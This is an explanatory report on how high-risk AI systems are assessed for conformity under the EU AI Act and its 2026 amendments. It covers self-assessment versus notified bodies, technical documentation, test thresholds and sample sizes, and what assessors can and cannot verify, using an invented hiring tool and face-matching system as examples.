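# Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems: what assessors can verify by testing and where the evidence falls short

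## What must be shown before a high-risk AI system is sold in the EU?

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing whether a product meets its legal requirements. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have long had to complete one before selling in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends this practice to artificial intelligence. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, a company must show that the system meets a list of legal requirements, and it must keep the evidence for the authorities to inspect. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them and changed some of their details through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI".

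The Act sets its rules according to risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, places strict requirements on high-risk uses, and leaves most other systems alone apart from some disclosure duties. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, uses hiring as an example of why such rules are needed. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

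### AI under product law

The EU modelled its rules for high-risk AI on its product safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 9* confirms that they follow the New Legislative Framework, a group of EU acts from 2008 and 2019 that governs the sale of many regulated goods. Across the framework, legislators usually set general requirements, standards organisations work out the technical detail, manufacturers prove that their products comply, and national authorities police what is on sale.

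The AI Act places the burden of proof on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. An employer or hospital that only uses the system is a deployer. But a company that gives a general chatbot a new, high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, even if it built none of the underlying technology.

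Depending on the system, the provider either assesses conformity itself, under a procedure called "internal control", or brings in a notified body. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated, which gives it the legal power to carry out third-party assessments. It is called "notified" because the state notifies the Commission and the other member states. Designation is separate from accreditation, in which a national accreditation body formally confirms that an assessor or laboratory is competent for a stated task.

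A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support EU law. Following one is voluntary, but a system that does so gains a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. Authorities then treat the requirements as met unless someone shows otherwise. This rule is in Article 40 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on data quality creates no presumption about cybersecurity.

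When the assessment is complete, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the provider's own statement that the system conforms, although people often mistake it for government approval. No public authority has to examine the product before it is marked. The provider must keep the supporting documents for ten years and use them to demonstrate conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

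### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk through Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws, among other routes. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party assessment. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under the Omnibus, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

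The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the EU instead writes equivalent requirements into each sector's rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use, whatever its technology. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider who relies on this exemption must document the reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which roughly means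 evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data.

Two invented products, both under Annex III, show what this means in practice.

A small software company sells employers a hiring tool that scores and ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. The tool sends each CV to a general-purpose language model rented from a larger company, and the small company adds its own instructions, scoring rules and interface. Because the tool scores individuals on their personal data, it almost certainly profiles them and so cannot use the Article 6 exemption from high-risk status. The small company is the provider, so it must prove that the product conforms even though it neither trained nor controls the language model, the product's most important part. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information,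 technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply.

The other product is a face-matching system. Cameras in a railway station film passers-by, and the software compares each face with a database of reference photographs and alerts an operator to likely matches. This is "remote biometric identification" because the people filmed do nothing to take part and may not know it is happening. The Act bans most live use of such systems by police in public places, so this example is limited to a use that the law permits. The company that sells the system trained the matching model itself. A notified body may have to be involved in the system's assessment, whereas the hiring company assesses its own tool.

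Whether two photographs show the same person has a right answer, even when it is hard to establish, but there is often no ranking of two applicants that everybody would accept.

### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds a duty on the company behind it. In the amended text they come to this:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies, estimates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
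- Article 10, data: training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for harmful bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before sale, the provider compiles a file on design, data, tests and risks from which an authority or notified body can judge compliance.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system logs events automatically.
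- Article 13, transparency: deployers receive instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, its limits and its known risks.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can monitor the system in use, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps to it throughout its life.
- Article 17, quality management: the provider maintains written procedures for building, testing, changing and monitoring its systems.

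Some of these requirements are easy to check, such as whether the system keeps logs. Article 14 adds a rule for the face-matching system that is almost as concrete. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Other requirements are harder to check because they depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently".

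Under Article 9, the provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them before sale. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, as the plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* repeats. But the Act gives no figure for the threshold the hiring company must use to test its tool, and doesn't even specify what accuracy means for a ranking of job applicants.

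### Why the dates moved

The high-risk rules were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I products. Those dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards and guidance and to member states' delay in setting up national authorities. They argue that keeping the original dates would have raised compliance costs without justification. Niestadt (2026), in a European Parliament briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the Commission's consultations showed member states had been slow to designate assessors as well.

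The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

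The Commission first proposed that the rules apply six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and Council replaced that mechanism with fixed delays, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, so the problem that justified the delay could return.

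Industry groups welcomed the postponement, and some telecommunications associations wanted a longer one. Niestadt reports that NGOs and citizens disputed the need to revise the timetable, and that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, raised the delay among its concerns. For sixteen more months, employers may use a ranking tool to help reject job applicants even though its maker has not had to prove anything under these rules. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the European Commission calls existing law insufficient for the problems AI raises.

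The treatment of older systems strengthens the objection, because each month of postponement adds to the products that may never have to meet the high-risk rules. Under the amended Article 111 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from those rules unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a provider that lawfully sold a single copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without any assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

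Without standards or assessors, however, the rules might have done little to protect people in practice. That argument has some force for the face-matching system, which may need a notified body before it can be sold. It is weaker for the hiring tool. Its provider needs no outside assessor and could have tested the tool and documented the results without waiting for a standard, though with less certainty that an authority would accept them. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

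### Documents, organisations and systems

Once the rules apply, "assessed" can refer to a document check, an audit of the organisation or a test of the system. An assessor who checks documents reads the technical file. The hiring company's file might include a report that the tool gave similar scores to otherwise identical CVs under men's and women's names. The assessor asks whether the test was suitable, whether the numbers add up and whether anything is missing. An assessor who audits the organisation checks whether someone actually reruns that comparison before each release, as the written procedure requires, and who has the authority to stop a release when the result is bad. An assessor who tests the system gives it inputs and measures the outputs, in this case by submitting the paired CVs and recording the scores.

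None of these activities can replace the others. Well-organised documentation may report the results of a poor experiment. A well-run company can build an inaccurate product and document it faithfully. Testing provides direct evidence of a system's behaviour, but only for the inputs and version tested.

Testing is also a form of measurement, and a bathroom scale shows how measurements can go wrong. Suppose someone steps on the scale three times in a minute and reads 70.1, 70.3 and 70.2 kilograms. These readings have good repeatability, which is agreement between results when the same team repeats a test with the same set-up. Then the scale at the doctor's surgery shows 67.9. The home scale may read heavy, or the surgery's may read light, but more weighings at home would not have revealed the difference. The measurements lack reproducibility, which is agreement between results when a different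 team or set-up carries out the same test.

Suppose that both scales show 70 kilograms, and the person concludes that they are in good health. The weight is correct, but the conclusion may still be wrong because weight is at best a rough sign of health, and more precise scales would not change that. This is a question of validity, which is whether a test measures the property that people use it to prove.

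A test of the face-matching system is repeatable if the provider's own engineers get the same error rate twice from the same footage, and reproducible if an outside laboratory gets it too. It is valid only if errors on that footage are a fair guide to errors in a crowded, badly lit station. The gap between reproducibility and validity can be wider for the hiring tool. Two laboratories might agree exactly on how the tool ranks a set of CVs without knowing whether the applicants at the top would do the job better than those at the bottom.

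## Which systems need an outside assessor?

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider assesses its own system. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for products such as lifts and medical devices whose own safety laws already require one. Article 43 sets out which procedure each provider follows. The Omnibus rewrote its paragraph on products, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* shows the old and new wording together.

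A provider can start by checking whether its system is high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product covered by Annex I. If so, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law. Since the Omnibus, this also applies to a Section A product that has a use listed in Annex III. For example, the maker of a medical device that recognises patients' emotions follows the medical device procedure, even though emotion recognition is a biometric use. For all other providers, the procedure depends on the system's use in Annex III, where the only distinction is between biometrics and all other uses.

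| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), with standards or common specifications fully applied | Internal control (Annex VI) or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Optional |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body; for police, immigration and asylum authorities and EU institutions, a market surveillance authority |
| Biometrics under the AI Office's supervision, where Annex VII is compulsory | Annex VII | A notified body acting for the Commission |
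| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control | None |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, lifts, toys and gas appliances | The product law's procedure, extended to the AI requirements and the quality management system | A notified body, unless the product law allows self-assessment and the manufacturer applies standards or common specifications for every AI requirement |
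| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery | The product law's procedure; Article 43 adds nothing | Depends on the product law |

### Biometrics and the rest of Annex III

Providers of biometric systems who have applied harmonised standards or common specifications may either use internal control or have a notified body assess their quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Other biometric providers must use Annex VII, including those who applied only part of the standards and those who had none to apply. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

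The rule is less clear when the standards themselves have gaps. For products, Article 43 requires standards that cover all the AI requirements, but it omits that wording for biometrics. A biometrics provider that has applied every existing standard might therefore argue that it has done enough, even if no standard covers human oversight. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter view that providers may use internal control only where standards are fully available and fully applied. Its four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body.

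Most of the standards are still in development, so on the stricter view the face-matching company would need a notified body if the rules applied today. Once all the standards exist and the Official Journal has cited them, the company can apply them and assess itself, even if its software scans every passenger in a busy station. The standards will therefore probably reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems.

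A provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products already on sale, does the notified body's job. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. One drawback is that the same authority may later have to investigate a system it approved. The rule matters only for biometric systems that go through Annex VII. Providers of other police software listed in Annex III use internal control.

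The hiring company must use internal control because employment is point 4 of Annex III. It may pay an auditor to check its work, but the auditor's report would not replace the company's own assessment.

### Products with their own safety laws

Most EU product laws take their assessment procedures from a common set of "modules", lettered A to H, set out in a 2008 decision, though medical devices have their own procedures. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. Under module B, a notified body examines the product's type, and the manufacturer uses another module to show that its units match that type. Under module H, a notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality assurance, and a variant called H1 adds an examination of the design.

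Jacobs and colleagues matched these procedures to every product category in Section A. They found each module in use for at least one category, often with several alternatives for the same product. Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors module H1, but among the product laws only those on lifts and cableways offer H1.

A mass-produced household gas appliance that uses AI to tune its combustion needs an outside assessor. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, uses the example of a gas appliance with such AI in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide. The mapping shows four options for a mass-produced appliance. All of them start with module B, in which a notified body examines the appliance, and they differ only in how later units are checked, for example by random inspection or by an audit of the production line.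 The notified body must also judge whether the appliance's software meets the AI Act's requirements.

The Omnibus changed what that judgement includes. Under the 2024 text, the notified body would have examined the AI system's technical documentation and, where necessary, tested the system. But if a manufacturer had combined module B with, for example, module F, which verifies finished products, nobody would have had to audit the quality management system behind the software. The amended Article 43(3) requires an assessment of that quality management system, followed by continuing surveillance. In the preamble, the European Union calls this a "technical correction", although it can add an audit and follow-up visits.

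Some product laws, such as those for toys and certain boats, let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer keeps this option only by also applying standards or common specifications that cover every AI requirement.

This condition once seemed to conflict with Article 6, which counts a product's AI as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. On a strict reading, a toy contains no high-risk AI if its manufacturer can avoid the notified body by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because the condition on AI standards would then never apply. The Omnibus supports them, since its preamble confirms that manufacturers may keep using the standards-based option for products that contain high-risk AI, which implies that such products exist. But it does not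 explain how the new surveillance of the quality management system, which Annex VII assigns to a notified body, would work when the manufacturer does its own assessment.

Two other changes may reduce how many products and requirements assessors deal with. Being part of a product no longer makes an AI system high-risk if the product needs a notified body only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the overlapping AI requirements can be limited.

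### What the borrowed procedures miss

Most of the product laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters chose procedures with other hazards in mind. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these procedures therefore miss risks specific to AI. A gas valve that passes a type examination should behave the same way next year, but an AI system that keeps learning may get worse after the inspection, for instance because its outputs feed back into its data and make it more biased. Even a system that stays the same may be too opaque for an assessor to predict its behaviour from one examination.

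They conclude that an assessor must also examine how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and that someone must keep monitoring the system while it is in use. Annex VII largely provides for both. But many of the product procedures, including modules B, C, F and G, require no audit or surveillance of the quality management system.

The Omnibus has made part of this criticism out of date. The article appeared on 17 July 2026, ten days before the amendment entered into force, and deals with the 2024 text and the Commission's proposal to change it. That proposal would have added the audit of the quality management system but dropped the clauses on technical documentation and testing. According to the article, an assessor could then have approved a company without assessing its AI system where a product law relied on quality assurance alone. The final text adds the audit and keeps those clauses,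 which avoids that gap and largely closes the older one.

The objection to how the EU AI Act classifies products still holds. The Act relies on each product law to decide which products are dangerous enough to need a notified body. It makes no allowance for danger that AI might add, even though its preamble states that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

The paper's most worrying example is custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill the patient. Device law puts such software in class III, its highest risk class, but exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment by a notified body unless they are class III implants, which this software is not. Because device law doesn't require that assessment, the AI Act does not count the software as high-risk under the product route, and its maker also escapes the Act's requirements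 for high-risk systems. The paper calls for an urgent correction, but the Omnibus amended Article 6 without making one.

### Vehicles, machinery and the dispute over medical devices

Cuatrecasas also mentions lane assistance, whose failure could cause a collision. The AI Act classifies such a system as high-risk, but Article 43 does not apply to it because vehicles are in Section B. Vehicle law still applies, but no one has to assess the system against the AI Act's requirements until the EU adds equivalent ones to vehicle law. Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for doing so.

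For machinery, which their mapping still places in Section A, the legislators did set a deadline. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's, including the duties on quality management and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

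The Machinery Regulation separately requires an outside assessor for machinery in which machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. The rule does not cover safety software without such behaviour, even if it is AI.

Medical devices were nearly moved to Section B, as machinery was. The industry association MedTech Europe supported the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer, whose maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. It argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat that work without making patients safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful duties attached to it.

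The industry's argument applies more to a second, separate assessment than to Article 43, which makes the AI requirements part of the device assessment. Parliament nevertheless favoured moving the AI requirements into the device laws. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the Council's preference for keeping both sets of rules prevailed.

The dispute may return. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes. Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that keeps most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

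### When the AI Office takes charge

The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for some third-party assessments. The office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the new Article 75(1e), if one of these systems is high-risk and Article 43 requires an outside assessor, the office is responsible for assessing and testing it before sale.

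The Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. It can immediately take the work away from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to take this route. The rule for companies that use their own models excludes products in Annex I, and Article 43 requires no outside assessor for systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The route therefore applies mainly to biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition system that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model without fully applying the standards.

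Neither example company qualifies for supervision by the AI Office. The face-matching company trained a model for one narrow task, and the hiring company rents its model from someone else. If the supplier of that model launched a rival hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it, but the supplier would still do its own assessment before selling the tool, because hiring systems use internal control regardless of who makes them.

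### Should providers assess themselves?

One argument against self-assessment is that providers have an incentive to pass their own systems. A company that makes a hiring tool chooses what to measure, sets the pass mark, runs the test and decides whether the tool has passed, and it can sell the tool only if it passes. Rejected applicants cannot check the company's work.

Self-assessment also checks the quality management system only once. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VI has no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. Since the Omnibus extended that surveillance to Section A products, an outside auditor will return to check on the maker of the gas appliance, although nobody has to return to the hiring company. Jacobs and colleagues work for an accreditation body, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment. But their argument that one inspection reveals little about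 a changing system does not depend on that interest, and it applies to hiring software as much as to appliances.

The division in Article 43 is also odd from the point of view of testing. It can require an outside assessor for face matching, which has right answers, but never for ranking job applicants, which often has none. Without an agreed measure of a good ranking, a notified body that judged accuracy might only replace the company's opinion with its own. But it could still make simpler checks, such as whether the company ran the bias test that its file describes.

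Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too. Legal scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues have criticised the EU for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A provider that can choose among notified bodies may prefer a lenient one. The AI Office route reduces this problem because the Commission assigns the work, but the provider still pays.

The practical arguments for self-assessment are the cost of outside assessment and the shortage of assessors. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes the inconsistent costs and unclear timelines that medical device manufacturers have faced with outside assessment. The EU has responded with new rules on quotations and deadlines, but notified bodies doubt that they have the resources to meet them. Requiring outside assessment in all eight areas of Annex III could create similar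 queues, and a small company with one product would find it hardest to wait.

Supporters can also point to supervision after sale. National authorities can demand the hiring company's documentation, and under the amended Article 77 a public body that enforces discrimination law can obtain it through those authorities. Product liability also puts some pressure on the provider, because a CE marking does not protect it from claims. But these safeguards mostly apply once the tool is ranking applicants, and they depend on authorities that many member states have been slow to set up.

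The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to require them everywhere in December 2027, but it is weak grounds for exempting seven areas permanently, because assessors have little incentive to build expertise in hiring software if no provider needs their approval. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of Annex VII to the other areas of Annex III after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block such an extension. The Commission could extend just the part of Annex VII that requires an outside audit of the hiring software provider's quality management system, without requiring a full examination of the tool.

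## What does an assessor examine and test?

Every conformity assessment under the AI Act relies heavily on the technical documentation, whether a notified body or the provider itself carries out the assessment. The assessor may then inspect data, ask for more evidence or test the system, but how much of this it does depends largely on what the documentation shows. A notified body could approve a face-matching system without testing it on any photographs.

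### The technical documentation

Annex IV of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up copy, lists nine items the file must contain. The first is a general description of the system, including its purpose, version, hardware and instructions for use. The second and longest covers how the provider built the system: the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, and any pre-trained models from other companies. Later items include the system's limits and foreseeable side effects, the risk management system, the standards the provider applied and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

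Most of the test evidence belongs under one point of the second item. The provider must describe its test procedures, the main characteristics of its test data, and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. It must also include the test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other items require the provider to report the system's accuracy for particular groups of people and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system.

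The file should include all test reports, so if the hiring company ran its paired-CV test five times and only the last result looked good, the other four reports belong there too. An assessor may not notice that a report is missing, but could find the gap by comparing the reports with the logs, and the signatures show whom to ask.

The file would contain some of what a second team needs to repeat the tests, such as software versions and a description of the computing resources. But Annex IV does not require the test data, the number of runs or how much the results varied between runs.

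Small companies may submit a shorter version on a form that the Commission has to draw up, and notified bodies must accept it. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The hiring company could probably use the form, so the amount of test evidence in its file will depend partly on what the Commission includes in the form.

### Tests with a pass mark set in advance

The Act does not define the "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider must set under Article 9 before it tests the system. Every face-matching system makes some errors, so the term most naturally means limits on how often errors may occur. The provider chooses those limits unless a standard sets them.

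A provider that sets the threshold before testing cannot choose one just below the result. An assessor can check which came first by comparing dates, but Annex IV requires a date on the test reports and not on the document that sets the threshold.

The number of test cases matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the face-matching company allows one false alert per 10,000 passers-by. It tests the software on 3,000 people who are not in the database and gets no false alerts. If the true rate of false alerts is p, the chance of getting none among n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, ten times the company's limit, the chance of getting no false alerts in this test would be about 5%.

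The clean result is therefore weak evidence that the system meets its limit. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the false alert rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need to test about 30,000 people (3/p, where p is the limit) without a single false alert. In a station with 50,000 passers-by a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about five false alerts a day, and one in 1,000 would produce about 50.

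Article 10 requires test data to have "the appropriate statistical properties" but sets no sample size or confidence level, so the assessor has to judge whether the test was large enough to support the provider's claim. Article 9 allows the company to test its software in real-world conditions, such as a working station, but does not require this.

The instructions for use must state the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires and name the metrics behind it. Article 13 also requires the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity, any known circumstances that could affect those levels and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The assessor can compare these statements with the test reports. If the face-matching company declares that its software finds 98% of the people in the database, a signed report should contain that figure for the version on sale. If the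 same report shows that the software does much worse in poor light, the instructions should mention it.

None of these provisions requires a test to be reproducible, and neither do the Act's rules on quality management, the technical file or the two assessment procedures. The closest wording is in Articles 9 and 15, which require systems to "perform consistently". But that requirement applies to the system, and a reliable system can still have a test report too vague for a second laboratory to follow. Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Those methods could make reproducibility a condition, but the Act does not require them to.

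### The face-matching system under Annex VII

Suppose the face-matching company cannot rely fully on standards and so must follow Annex VII. It submits one application for its quality management system and another for the AI system's technical documentation. The first lists every AI system that the quality management system covers. In both, the company declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and choosing the most favourable result. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, expects each notified body to design its own application form.

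The notified body first assesses the company's quality management system against the 13 points of Article 17. The most important points for testing cover the written procedures for examining and validating the AI system, how often staff must carry them out, and how the company collects and labels data. The notified body then sends the company its decision and the reasons for it.

The notified body next examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it receives full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. The face-matching system's data are largely photographs and video. An assessor could look for people who appear in both the training and the test data, since the software may recognise them more easily than people it was not trained on. The assessor could also count how many test images show older people, dark skin or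 bad lighting, and check a sample of the labels for mistakes.

If the file leaves doubts, the notified body may demand more evidence or further tests from the company. Annex VII requires the body to run its own tests only where it "is not satisfied with the tests carried out by the provider", and then only "as appropriate". For example, it could add volunteers to the database, have them walk past the cameras at rush hour and count how many the software misses.

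This order saves time and money because the assessor does not have to repeat sound work, but a convincing report makes an independent test less likely. An assessor who only reads the report will struggle to notice if the program that calculated the error rate contains a mistake, or if the company tested a different version from the one it sells.

A notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers the system learned in training, only as a last resort. It must need this access to judge conformity, have exhausted all other reasonable means, and make a reasoned request. Access is also subject to the law on trade secrets. These conditions protect a valuable asset of the company, but they make it difficult for an assessor to investigate a suspected hidden weakness. The assessor must first show that the other methods were insufficient, and those methods may have found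 nothing wrong.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". As the name suggests, the body has mostly assessed documentation. The certificate identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

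After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically and may visit the places where it designs and tests its systems. The notified body may also retest certified systems, though it doesn't have to. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits. For comparison, AESIA says notified bodies supervise medical devices through yearly follow-up audits, unannounced visits and a full review every five years. The company must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, so that the notified body can decide whether they require a new assessment.

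### The three checks of internal control

The hiring company follows Annex VI, which has only four short points. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

Annex VI does not mention testing. Article 9 requires it, and the results should already be in the file by the time of the assessment. AESIA interprets the second check more broadly. It advises providers to collect the documentation, confirm that it covers every requirement, and then assess the system against each requirement by whatever method suits it, including new trials and tests. It also advises them to document these steps and to assign the third check to qualified staff who know the system.

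The guide then says that, after the three checks, the assessment "will be understood to have been carried out and passed". The Act does not support reading this literally, which would make it impossible to fail. The purpose of the assessment is to show whether the system meets the requirements, and a company that finds a failure must fix it before sale. Internal control is still weak on this point, because Annex VI describes no procedure for a negative result and nobody outside the company would hear of one. Annex VII, by contrast, requires a notified body to refuse a certificate to a system that fails and to explain why.

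The procedures also differ in who can question the evidence. A notified body can ask to see the face-matching company's data and demand another test. At the hiring company, the person who asks for another test may have the same manager as the person who would have to delay the launch.

### What an assessor can test, read or only judge

The Act states what a system must achieve but says little about how to check it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's obligations under 11 requirements, divides these into 48 narrower ones and assigns 66 verification methods to them. The five researchers, from public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, drew on international standards, an auditors' manual and research papers where the Act was too vague.

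Each assessment method has a type and a target. A "test" measures how the system behaves, and a "control" checks a document, a procedure or a safeguard. The target can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For example, stress testing is a test of processes, while checking that users are told they are dealing with AI is a control on the final product.

Only 13 of the 66 methods are tests. Five of these test technical robustness, for example by attacking the system or checking whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. An assessor following the scheme would confirm that an operator can overrule the face-matching software, but would not measure how often operators notice a wrong match.

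An assessor could complete even some of the tests by reading a good report. For "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor examines whether someone has conducted such attacks. For "stress testing", the assessor checks whether the system has been run under extreme loads.

Buscemi and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point that others can extend. Some of its methods, such as checking for an independent ethics committee, go beyond Articles 9 to 15. Buscemi and colleagues applied the scheme to software that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The case shows what evidence each method might produce, but several entries describe future plans, and the paper gives no overall verdict on whether the software would pass. The scheme has no category for judgement, which the Act's wording makes unavoidable, so the table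 below adds one.

| Requirement | What a test can show | What documents can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether the system meets the provider's thresholds | Which risks the provider found, and whether it set the thresholds before testing | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Data (Article 10) | Missing groups, wrong labels, overlap between training and test data | Where the data came from and who labelled them | Whether the data are "sufficiently representative" |
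| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Nothing directly | Whether every item of Annex IV is present | Whether the file is clear enough to support a decision |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether an event appears in the log | Which events the provider chose to log | Whether those events are enough to trace a risk |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Whether deployers understand the instructions in a trial | Whether the instructions agree with the test reports | Whether the system is "sufficiently transparent" |
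| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether people can stop the system and notice planted errors | Who oversees the system and with what tools | Whether the oversight is in proportion to the risk |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Error rates, behaviour under disturbance, resistance to known attacks | Which metrics the provider chose and why | Which level is "appropriate" |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Nothing directly | Written procedures, and records that staff follow them | Whether the effort suits the size of the company |

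Record-keeping is the easiest of these to test. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. An assessor can run one search and check whether the entries appear.

For most of the other requirements, a test produces a number, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough. Two competent assessors could agree that the face-matching software misses 4% of the people in its database but disagree about whether that error rate is "appropriate" for a railway station.

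### Outputs, data and the model itself

How much an assessor can test depends on its access to the system. If it sees only outputs, it can still choose inputs and measure the results, which is enough to estimate an error rate or compare the scores of paired CVs. But it cannot tell whether the test images were also in the training data, and it usually has to guess why an error occurred. It also learns little about kinds of input it did not think to try.

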